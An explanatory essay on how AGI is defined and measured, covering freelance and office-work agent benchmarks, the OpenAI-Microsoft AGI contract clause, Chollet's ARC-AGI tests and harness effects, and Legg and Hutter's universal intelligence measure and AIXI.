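The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests AI agents on entire freelance projects that clients had commissioned. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it contains 240 projects in 23 fields, which represent over 6,000 hours of work worth more than $140,000. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and human judges decide whether a paying client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

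The best agent successfully completed 2.5% of projects when the index came out. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026, nearly twice the score of the next best model. Some of that rise may come from a better harness, because the testers also added a second agent that criticises the first one's work until it improves.

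Even Fable 5's better efforts tend to have flaws that a client would notice. Its redesign of an engagement ring for a stone of a different shape looked good from a distance but had crude prongs. On an architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its 3D model was malformed. A judge has to open the 3D model in the right software to catch this. An automated judge gave GPT-5.5 17.9%, while humans gave it 6.25%.

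Other tests cover office routines. *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) bases its tasks on how customers use Zapier, a service that connects business software. An agent might have to read a policy document, find the right customer among misleading records, and update the calendar, the inbox and the sales database. The public version has 600 tasks, split equally among finance, human resources, marketing, operations, sales and support, according to *AssetForge* (2026). A program checks only whether the correct data ended up in the right places.

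In April 2026, the best models scored below 10%. By September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* listed 41.4% for Astra and 18.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis gave the same two models 69% and 60% on its own implementation of the benchmark, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing which implementation produced it.

*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) is broader, with over 1,000 tasks in 55 fields chosen with the help of the federal list of occupations. More than 250 industry experts helped write the tasks. In June 2026, agents fully completed on average less than 1% of the hardest tier. OpenAI's launch table gives a single figure of 59.3% for Astra, with no breakdown by tier, so it doesn't show how Astra does on the hardest tasks.

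### Why short tasks overstate job performance

GDPval's tasks are unusually clear. Expert graders rated 89% of the public ones well specified, according to *DAYJOB* (2026). At work, people often spend much of their time figuring out what a client wants and where to find the information. Patwardhan and colleagues tested GPT-5 with instructions cut to 42% of their original length, leaving out details like where to look in the files and how to approach the problem. It did worse, mostly because it struggled to work out the missing context. GDPval also leaves out tasks that require talking to colleagues, using a company's own software or knowing things that nobody has written down.

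Errors can also accumulate. Suppose a job has 20 steps, each of which relies on the one before, and a system gets each step right 95% of the time. It will finish the job without a mistake only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). People make mistakes too, but they often notice and fix them. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) points out that a test that ends with one deliverable can't measure whether an agent recovers from failures or learns from its own history.

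Length isn't the only thing that makes a project hard for agents, however. On the Remote Labor Index, agents did no worse on projects that had taken people longer, which is some evidence against forecasts that rely on time horizons. Models can also rank differently on the two kinds of test. Artificial Analysis found that Astra did worse than Sol on GDPval tasks but about 90 Elo points better on projects lasting several weeks with thousands of files.

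GDPval may understate what models can do, because it compares them with professionals who are more experienced than most workers and gives them no feedback. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to check its work carefully, and picked the best of several attempts, its win rate rose by five percentage points. Still, the Remote Labor Index is probably a better guide than GDPval to whether a machine can replace an employee, at least for the kinds of work the index covers.

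### The definition as a contract term

For several years, OpenAI and Microsoft had a contract that depended on when AGI arrived. When Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI planned to license only its "pre-AGI technologies" to the company. Willison (2026) recounts in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. The companies therefore needed a way to tell when that had happened.

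In December 2024, The Information reported, based on documents OpenAI had given to investors, that under a 2023 agreement OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, the contract combined this condition with wording much like the charter's. The profit condition made AGI easier to verify but tied it to factors other than ability, so a system that outperformed people at every job might still have fallen short if competitors sold similar systems cheaply.

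In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would now last through 2032, even if AGI came sooner, according to OpenAI (2025). But its share of OpenAI's revenue would end when the panel confirmed AGI, and its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end then or in 2030, whichever came first. The announcement gave no criteria for the panel to use.

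Microsoft and OpenAI said in February 2026 that the contractual definition of AGI and the process were unchanged. Two months later they agreed on fixed terms, which give Microsoft a non-exclusive licence through 2032 and a share of OpenAI's revenue through 2030, up to a total cap. OpenAI (2026) described these payments as "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took this to mean that the AGI clause was gone, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reported the same.

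OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless*. He seems to have been right about its use in a contract. OpenAI and Microsoft tried tying the term to a sum of money and to the judgment of a panel of experts, but ended up using dates instead.

### Ability and economic effect

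The main objection to defining AGI by economically valuable work is that a machine's economic effect depends on deployment, law and cost as much as on ability. A system might diagnose illnesses better than doctors and still change very little because the law requires a doctor's signature or hospitals can't connect it to their records.

Defenders of the definition can reply that the charter requires systems to outperform people, whether or not anyone has deployed them. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy, so figures on adoption and growth lag behind what machines can do, and testing ability directly gives earlier warning. This is a good defence, but it weakens part of the definition's appeal. If a machine could qualify decades before most people felt any effect, the definition doesn't closely track the impact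 on society.

Sources also disagree about how much of the gap between test scores and economic effect comes from slow adoption. OpenAI's *AI for human agency* describes a "capability overhang", in which people use only part of what models can do, and reports that a typical power user uses seven times as much computing power as a typical user. *Agents' Last Exam* attributes the gap largely to tests that don't measure sustained, real work.

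The freelance market offers a rough check. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelancing platform Upwork, found that demand was shifting between services and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours. Freelance work therefore seems to be changing more than disappearing, which fits the 15.8% on the Remote Labor Index better than the 74% on GDPval. But both companies have an interest in the result, and growth in AI-related projects doesn't show what happened to freelancers whose services clients stopped buying.

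Cost also depends partly on ability. The Remote Labor Index testers allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project. Because the model succeeds on fewer than one project in six, spending the full $150 each time would bring the cost of each acceptable result to about $950. The professionals' work was worth about $580 per project. With the same spending, a model that always succeeded would cost only $150 per acceptable result.

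The best evidence that ability is still part of the gap comes from Epoch AI, which studies AI progress. Epoch tested models on tasks its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and held them to the standard it expects of people. In October, the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In November, Epoch tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met the standard for an employee. Epoch is one small organisation with unusual work, but it was actively trying to hand that work over to models, so neither law nor reluctance explains the result.

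## AGI as learning new skills efficiently

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet argued for measuring how efficiently a system learns to do things that nobody prepared it for. Judging machines by abilities or jobs measures what they can already do. Chollet thought this was the wrong thing to measure, because developers can give a system as much skill at a task as they like. They can write knowledge of the task into it or train it on enormous numbers of examples, and it may still be useless at anything else.

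Like Mitchell, Chollet thinks a single skill is weaker evidence about a machine than about a person. A person who plays chess well must have learned the game, and someone who can learn chess can learn many other things, but a chess program may have learned nothing. Chollet thinks the program's play shows the intelligence of the researchers who wrote it. He concludes that no single skill can show that a machine is intelligent, unless the skill is learning a broad range of new tasks.

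### The definition in symbols

Chollet defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over some range of tasks. In simplified form, each task that a system learns contributes

w × S × G / (P + E)

and the system's intelligence is the average over all the tasks in the range. If the system sometimes fails to learn a task, the failures count as zero.

- w is how much the tester values the task.
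- S is the level of skill that counts as having learned it.
- P, for priors, is how much of the solution the system has before it starts. Chollet measures this against the length of the shortest computer program that solves the task. Only relevant knowledge counts.
- E, for experience, is the relevant new information that the system receives during practice, on the same scale. A slow learner that misses a lesson pays for it again next time, so E can exceed 1.
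- G, for generalisation difficulty, is how much of the solution is still missing if you have only the system's starting knowledge and the simplest program that fits the practice examples. It runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose two systems learn a card game to the same standard, with w and S set to 1, and both start with P = 0.2 and face G = 0.4. They watch the same 100 hands, and each hand gives a system new information worth 3% of the solution until it has learned all it needs. The first system needs only ten hands, so its E is 0.3 and it scores 0.4 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.8. The second needs all 100, so its E is 3 and it scores 0.4 / (0.2 + 3) = 0.125. Both would get the same mark in an exam at the end, but the first is 6.4 times as intelligent on Chollet's scale. The ratio is less than ten because the denominator also includes P, which is the same for both systems. A third system, whose programmer wrote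 in the whole strategy, has nothing left to generalise, so its G is 0 and it scores 0 however well it plays.

The formula doesn't set a threshold for AGI. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs Chollet's tests, sets one in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The comparison with humans reflects Chollet's view that human tasks are the only range researchers can meaningfully test, although he thinks human intelligence is itself highly specialised.

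*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) welcomes the definition but doubts that it covers everything people mean by intelligence. For instance, a retired surgeon who learns slowly but gives superb advice would score badly, though someone hiring an adviser would care more about the advice than the speed of learning. Chollet wouldn't necessarily object, since he offers his definition as a guide for research and doesn't claim it is the only correct one.

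### The puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

Nobody can calculate the score for a real system, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program that solves a task. Chollet therefore designed a test meant to hold priors and experience constant, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1.

Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, 3.3 on average. A rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. For example, a red shape might slide until it touches a blue one, or new squares might complete a symmetrical pattern. The test-taker then gets another starting grid and has to choose the size of the resulting grid and fill it in. Every square must be right, and the original test allowed three attempts. Each puzzle has its own rule, and Chollet kept 200 of the 1,000 puzzles private so that developers couldn't prepare for them.

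The puzzles are meant to require only "core knowledge", a term from developmental psychology for assumptions that humans seem to be born with. These assumptions are about objects (they hold together and don't vanish), agents that pursue goals, small numbers, and basic geometry. Chollet left out words, arrows and pictures of familiar things because people have to learn those.

The best language model score on ARC-AGI-1 rose from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to only 5% with GPT-4o in 2024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. At the end of that year, a preview of o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, reached 75.7%, and a version using 172 times as much computing power reached 87.5%. OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI*. Chollet's rules always allowed practice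 on the public training puzzles, which he didn't expect to help people much, but this practice gives a machine experience that the score doesn't account for.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in 2025, with puzzles designed to resist systems that had beaten the first version through sheer computing power. ARC Prize gave each puzzle to between two and ten people, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) concludes that people can solve all of them without training. This result describes people as a group, and a typical person wouldn't necessarily get 100%. The best of 1,455 teams in the 2025 competition scored 24%, at $0.20 per puzzle.

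Commercial models soon scored much higher. ARC Prize lists GPT-5.6 at 92.5% in July 2026 and GPT-6.2 at 95.8% in November. By March, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* had already described both versions as effectively saturated, and credited much of this to the software around the models.

### The games of ARC-AGI-3

In March 2026 ARC Prize moved from puzzles to small games without instructions. According to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a system gets a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours at each turn, along with a list of the moves it may make. It has to find out what the squares represent, what each move does and what counts as winning. ARC Prize says this tests exploration, modelling the environment, setting goals and planning. The earlier puzzles didn't require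 exploration because they provided all the examples at the start.

ARC Prize scores each level by comparing the number of moves a system uses with a baseline from people playing for the first time. A system gets 100% only if it completes every level of every game at least as efficiently as the human baseline. A system that wastes moves before finding the solution loses credit for them. Counting moves brings the test closer to Chollet's formula, since each move gives the system some experience.

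When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model scored 0.51%. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18% in ARC Prize's spring tests. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in early July, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% about two weeks later.

In September, GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness. It used fewer moves than the median tested person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize observed it turning unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and inventing its own shorthand to track play. With the standard harness, more thinking made it cheaper to run. It scored 38.6% and cost about $48,000 at the medium thinking setting, while at the maximum setting it needed fewer moves and cost about $26,000.

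### Why the harness changes the score

Each move is a separate request to the language model, which has access only to what the harness includes in that request. If the harness leaves out the model's earlier thinking, the model can't build on it and has to work out the game again every turn.

Puzzled by GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores, OpenAI looked into them in July. The official harness kept a record of moves and brief notes but deleted the model's private reasoning after each move, and it dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (凤凰网, 2026). OpenAI preserved the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction, which condenses a long conversation so that the model can keep using what it has learned. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced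 about a sixth as much output. Sol also solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses. With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. These are the scores of four recent models:

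| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The harness can change which model comes first. GPT-6.2 Astra leads with the adapter, and Claude Fable 5.2 with the standard harness. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that GPT-6 Astra got 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning setting turned off, far more than it scored in the standard harness at maximum effort. Constantin also criticises a popular comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, because Sol got that score with the standard harness.

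But Constantin's headline goes too far, because the harness and the model both matter a lot. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%. When OpenAI gave Sol preserved reasoning and compaction, its score rose to 38.3%, still far below 99.9%.

The standard harness score is better for ranking models, because the harness treats every company's model alike. The adapter score seems fairer for comparing a model with a person, because people playing a game remember what they were thinking two moves ago. The adapter also doesn't tell the model anything about the games. In *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet told The Decoder that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue", which he can accept if the companies clearly report the settings and the cost.

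Some harnesses do more than preserve memory. Zeng and colleagues built one called Schema, which has a model write each game's rules as a computer program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan. With Schema, Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 together reached 99% on the public games, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 95%. Zeng and colleagues reran the games on which a model had done badly and kept the better score, which raises the results a little. More importantly, they had worked out a good strategy for unfamiliar games and built it into the harness. On Chollet's definition that strategy is a prior, so the model shouldn't get all the credit for the results.

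### The results of December 2026

ARC Prize also runs competitions on Kaggle, where entries have to work offline on limited hardware. This excludes the largest commercial models and stops teams from getting a high score by using more computing power. On 4 December 2026 it announced that four teams had passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*. Yi-Chia Chen came first with 91.25%, compared with 24% for the previous year's winner. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, but no one claimed its $700,000 grand prize.

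One of the leading systems does this with a smaller model. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, started from an open model with 176 billion parameters (adjustable connections) and compressed it to fit the hardware. In the games, the system tries a few moves at a time and saves confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts to files it can consult later. The developers didn't train it on the test games. It scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3 and 87.22% on the ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. Frieder credits many small improvements. Still, the files serve much the same purpose as OpenAI's preserved reasoning, and the winners of the competition's paper prize also gave a model a complete, searchable history of what it had seen and done.

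### What a perfect score shows

ARC Prize doesn't claim that GPT-6.2 Astra is AGI. It says the tests measure the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI, so a perfect score means that one known gap has closed. Astra has a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, but in the same month that ARC Prize listed it, Epoch AI found that the model fell short of the standard for an employee. Chollet wrote in 2019 that a good benchmark should come with evidence of how success on it relates to success at real tasks. Astra's results suggest that this relation is weak at the top of the ARC-AGI-3 scale.

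*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises the possibility that ARC measures skill at one kind of puzzle instead of general intelligence. The scores give this some support, because what models learned about the grid puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 helped them little with the grid games in ARC-AGI-3. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 had 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Part of that difference came from the harness, but smaller models showed a similar pattern months later. Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines released in November, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3.

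A more basic problem is that an ARC score leaves out most of the denominator in Chollet's formula. ARC-AGI-3 counts the moves a system makes in a game but not what it learned beforehand. In 2019 Chollet said that such a test should not be used on systems with much more prior knowledge than humans are born with, which rules out every leading language model. These models were trained on text about puzzles, games and programming, and possibly on earlier ARC tasks. Their scores therefore show that they can learn a new game quickly after all that preparation, which is impressive and useful but isn't the comparison he set out to make.

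Joscha Bach, a cognitive scientist, similarly objects that current systems need far more data than a person does. This objection only partly fits Chollet's definition, because his formula ignores irrelevant knowledge. Training on every novel in print would lower the intelligence score a model gets for playing a grid game by almost nothing, while training on thousands of similar games would lower it a great deal. Nobody has a good way to measure how much of a model's training was relevant.

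Some researchers avoid the problem by training on very little data. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small model from scratch on about a thousand ARC puzzles in an hour and a half on one graphics card. It scored 44% on the first version of ARC and 7% on the second. CompressARC, which won third place among ARC Prize's 2025 papers, used no pretraining or outside data and scored 20 to 34% on the first version and about 4% on the second. Vakde argues that ARC is still far from saturated as a test of learning from little data, which seems right. These systems are much closer to what Chollet wanted to compare with people, but they still perform far worse than people do.

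A percentage score also doesn't measure cost, which is another kind of efficiency. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the tests, found that systems with similar accuracy could differ in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand. Chollet's main formula doesn't include computing power, though he suggested that researchers could add it, along with time, energy and the risks a system takes while learning.

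### Whether the target moves

ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, aimed at what it calls the invention gap, meaning tasks that require new ideas instead of known ones. The foundation could be accused of moving the target, since it releases a harder test whenever machines pass the last one. Chollet quotes an older version of this complaint from the writer Pamela McCorduck, who noticed that whenever a computer learned to do something clever, such as play good checkers, critics would say "that's not thinking".

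Chollet answers that the critics had a point. He argues that a program that plays checkers shows that its programmers are intelligent, and that asking for evidence that the program can learn other things doesn't change the standard. ARC Prize adds that each version of its test covers abilities beyond those in the previous version. Replacing the test is also part of the method, since a test only works while developers don't know what it will contain. A fixed list, such as the ten requirements in Gary Marcus's bet, gives critics less reason to complain that the standard keeps changing, but it lets companies train for each item.

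This defence works as long as the definition stays the same. ARC Prize defines AGI by the skills that humans can acquire, so each new test should contain tasks that ordinary people can do without training. The first three versions at least aimed for that. Invention is harder to test this way, because most people rarely come up with a really new idea, and almost never on demand. If untrained people also fail ARC-AGI-4, a machine's failure won't show that it falls short of AGI as ARC Prize defines it.

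A test that people pass and machines fail shows a gap between them, but if both pass, other gaps may still exist. The best evidence that none remain would be a long, unsuccessful search for tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines. That hasn't happened yet, but models have done well on each new version of ARC-AGI sooner than on the one before. It took about five years for ARC-AGI-1, about a year for ARC-AGI-2, and less than six months for ARC-AGI-3.

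## Intelligence as a scale with a mathematical limit

The thresholds for AGI described so far all depend on what people can do. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wanted a measure that would work equally well for people, dogs, flies and robots, which IQ can't do because it only ranks a person against other people. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) took the features that experts' definitions had in common, defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned that definition into a formula. On the resulting scale, human level is one point among many, and the highest score belongs to an agent that can be defined mathematically but not built.

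### Environments and rewards

An agent is anything that chooses actions, and its environment is everything it interacts with. At each step the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward, a number measuring how well it is doing. Legg and Hutter use rewards because an agent may not understand language well enough to be told its task, just as animal trainers use treats. The rules of the environment determine what earns a reward, so specifying an environment also specifies a goal.

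Their example is a game in which someone tosses two 50-cent coins and the player guesses how many will land heads. A correct guess wins both coins. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the money is the reward. With fair coins, the best strategy is to guess one head every time, but an intelligent player would notice if the coins were biased and change strategy.

Legg and Hutter include every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. This covers games of chance, and they argue that it may well cover the physical universe, since no known law of physics is incomputable. They require the rewards in each environment to add up to at most 1. An agent's result in an environment, V, is its expected total reward there, so V is always between 0 and 1.

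### How the score weights environments

There are infinitely many computable environments, so they can't all count equally, and Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones. They appeal to Occam's razor, the principle that you should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence, and point out that IQ tests already rely on it. Most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8, but its next value is 58, and a tester would mark that answer wrong.

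Their measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces something. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. A long random string has high complexity, because there is usually no program much shorter than the string itself. For an environment, K is roughly the length of the shortest program that simulates it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, which is therefore 2 to the power of −K. The Legg-Hutter score of an agent π is

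Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every computable environment μ.

Suppose there are only two environments, with complexities of 3 and 10 bits and weights of 1/8 and 1/1,024. A specialist earns 1 in the simple environment and 0 in the complex one, while a generalist earns 0.8 and 0.9.

- Specialist: 1/8 × 1 + 1/1,024 × 0 = 0.125
- Generalist: 1/8 × 0.8 + 1/1,024 × 0.9 ≈ 0.101

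The specialist scores higher, even though it is useless in one of the two environments. The simple environment has 128 times the weight of the complex one, so the generalist's excellent result in the complex one adds less than 0.001 to its score. Breadth becomes an advantage only when there are many complex environments. If there were 29 of them at 10 bits each, and the generalist scored 0.9 in each while the specialist failed in all of them, the generalist's total would be slightly higher.

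The formula gives sensible rankings in the cases Legg and Hutter work through. Deep Blue gets a very low score, because chess is only one fairly complex environment. A simple program that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation would score higher, because almost any environment has some pattern that such a program can exploit. A program with a longer memory would do better, and one that plans ahead would do better still. They illustrate planning with a playground slide, where resting at the bottom gives a small immediate reward, while climbing gives no reward until the slide down, which gives a much larger one.

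A complex environment isn't necessarily difficult. One with elaborate rules is still easy if it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. The rules of go fit on a page, but it took decades to build a program that could beat the best players. Because simple environments can be this hard, a high score requires more than competence at trivial problems.

Legg and Hutter couldn't say where a person would fall on the scale. Much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from the human senses, so they wondered whether people might not score very high compared with some learning programs.

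Their measure also doesn't depend on how an agent gets its results. A program that looked up every answer in an impossibly large table would count as just as intelligent as one that worked the answers out, though the lookup program would score 0 on Chollet's scale.

### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

Hutter had already described an agent called AIXI, which turns out to have the highest possible Legg-Hutter score. It works like this:

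1. AIXI starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis about the world it is in. The simpler the environment, the higher its initial probability, in proportion to 2^(−K).
2. After each action, it compares the observation and reward with what each hypothesis predicted. Hypotheses that predicted well become more probable and the others become less so, according to Bayes' rule.
3. It combines the predictions of all the hypotheses, weighted by their current probabilities, to predict the results of every possible course of action.
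4. It takes the first action of the plan with the highest expected total reward, and then returns to step 2.

In the coin game, suppose AIXI had only two hypotheses, that the coins are fair (3 bits) or that they always land heads (6 bits). The odds start at 8 to 1 in favour of fair coins. Guessing one head would win about 44% of the time and guessing two about 33%, so AIXI guesses one. Then both coins land heads. Fair coins do this only a quarter of the time, so the odds drop to 2 to 1. Guessing two would now win 50% of the time and guessing one about 33%, so AIXI switches to two.

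AIXI explores without a separate instruction to do so. It tries unfamiliar actions when it expects the information to lead to more reward later, and stops when it doesn't.

AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with these weights. This is nearly true by definition. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves that an agent has the maximum Legg-Hutter score if and only if it acts optimally under the initial probabilities the score uses.

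AIXI does not necessarily do best in every environment. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays out twenty $10 notes and, for each one, asks "Yes or No?" A player who says yes gets the note. By the thirteenth note, an intelligent player will have learned to say yes, but the man plans to shoot anyone who says yes to that one. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive.

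AIXI can also fail to learn what it needs to, however long it runs. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, cite a 2011 proof that for any agent that never acts at random, including AIXI, there are computable environments in which it keeps falling well short of the best possible reward. They propose an alternative, AIQI, which predicts the total reward that would follow each action without modelling the environment, and occasionally acts at random. Under a technical assumption about its predictors, they prove that AIQI eventually gets arbitrarily close to the best reward any agent could get from the same position. An agent whose own mistake had left it in an inescapable trap could still meet this standard, because no agent could do better from there.

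### Approximating the limit

No computer can run AIXI. To find the complexity of an environment, you would have to rule out every shorter program, and there is no general way to tell whether a program will ever finish. Even if the complexities were known, considering every possible future would take an impractical amount of computation.

Legg and Hutter reply that a definition doesn't have to be a practical test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity. Nobody can check for every regularity, so in practice they use a collection of statistical tests. A test of intelligence could similarly use a sample of environments, with a measure of complexity that also counts a program's running time, which makes it computable. José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test had already done something like this for sequence puzzles, where continuing "a, d, g, j" has complexity 9 and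 continuing "c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d" has complexity 14. The C-Test gave plausible results when people took it, but it doesn't require the test-taker to act on an environment. Legg and Veness (2011) later tried to turn the full measure into a practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and found that this was not straightforward.

One approximation of AIXI, from 2011, uses a restricted family of models and samples possible futures instead of considering them all. In theory, an approximation can keep improving with more computing power, but brute-force methods need rapidly growing amounts of it for modest gains.

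An approximation may also be much worse than its average error suggests. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, studies an agent that plans with an imperfect copy of AIXI's predictor. A low average error in training can conceal large errors in complex environments, because these have little weight in the average. Suwandi proves that for infinitely many environments, the extra prediction error can be of the order of

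κ × η × 2^K

where η is the average error in training and κ measures how much more often the agent encounters a situation than it did in training. Ten more bits of complexity can therefore multiply the error by about a thousand, until it reaches the largest error possible. Planning adds to the problem, because the agent tends to choose actions whose results its model overestimates. This is a worst case, but it means that an agent close to AIXI on average need not behave like AIXI in the environment where someone uses it.

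### AGI, superintelligence and universal AI

Tim Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, use the scale to put human-level and superhuman machines in order in *From AGI to ASI*. They define three points:

- **AGI** is a system at roughly the median person's level, as noted earlier.
- **ASI** is a system that outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and that can do so on virtually every kind of task people care about. It would also be perhaps ten times faster.
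- **Universal AI** is AIXI, the endpoint that ever better ASIs could approach but never reach.

An ASI would have to produce, in about a year, something better than twenty thousand experts could produce in ten years, or 200,000 years of work. One spectacular achievement wouldn't be enough. Genewein and colleagues mention the AI-generated proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force, but a system that was superhuman only at mathematics would still be narrow. A system that matched human experts at everything would fall between AGI and ASI.

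The experts in this comparison have only the technology of 2010. Without this kind of restriction, people could always match an ASI by building one and asking it for the answer. Genewein and colleagues also considered defining ASI as a system whose performance doesn't improve when a large group of people helps it. They rejected this definition, partly because it might be much harder to meet if people can use AI to extend their own abilities.

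They don't give a Legg-Hutter score for any of the three points, and they say they don't use the score literally. The scale puts the points in order and sets an upper limit, but it doesn't provide a way to determine whether a particular system has reached AGI. A system with uneven abilities is even harder to judge, and they expect the first AGI to already be superhuman at many tasks.

AIXI begins with no experience, so it is comparable to the method for training a language model, not to the finished model. A fair comparison would give AIXI the same training data. The language model might still outperform AIXI on a particular set of benchmarks because its design suits them better, but Genewein and colleagues say that AIXI would eventually do better as the set grew broader.

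### Limits that apply to any intelligence

Even an ASI would not know everything or be able to do everything. Genewein and colleagues list six kinds of limit:

| Limit | What it restricts |
|---|---|
| Fundamental physics | Nothing sends information faster than light. Erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy, and a finite space with finite energy can hold only so much information. |
| Real time | Some experiments can't be simulated precisely enough, such as those on living organisms, economies or the weather, so they take as long as they take. |
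| Physical manipulation | Some arrangements of matter are logically possible but physically impossible to make. Building the others takes time, energy and materials. |
| Ignorance | Incomplete knowledge and imprecise measurements limit what anyone can predict or control. |
| Complexity theory | Some problems need an impractical amount of computation in the worst case, though approximate solutions often do well in practice. |
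| Logic | No program can determine, for every program, whether it will finish. Some mathematical statements are impossible to prove or disprove within a given system of axioms. |

For example, a superintelligence might design a drug in an afternoon, but if it couldn't simulate the human body well enough, a five-year study of the drug's effects would still take five years.

The theory of AIXI adds a limit on learning from data. AIXI's method of prediction makes the fewest mistakes on average over all computable environments, so no system can learn from less data on average.

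Predictions about particular inventions are hard to derive from these limits. Genewein and colleagues say that we can't tell from the limits whether an ASI could cure ageing or simulate an entire human brain. Nothing in the list implies that progress must stop at human ability, although practical bottlenecks could still slow it near that level.

### The choice of reference machine

The most damaging technical objection to the scale is that K, the length of the shortest program, depends on the programming language, or more strictly on the universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Legg and Hutter argued that the choice of machine makes little difference, because any such machine can imitate any other through an interpreter, so switching adds at most a fixed number of bits to K.

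A fixed number of bits hardly matters for a very long string, but each extra bit in an environment's description halves its weight in the intelligence score. In the earlier example, suppose another machine could describe the complex environment in 3 bits but needed 10 for the simple one. The specialist's score would drop from 0.125 to about 0.001 and the generalist's would rise to about 0.113, so a difference of seven bits would reverse their ranking.

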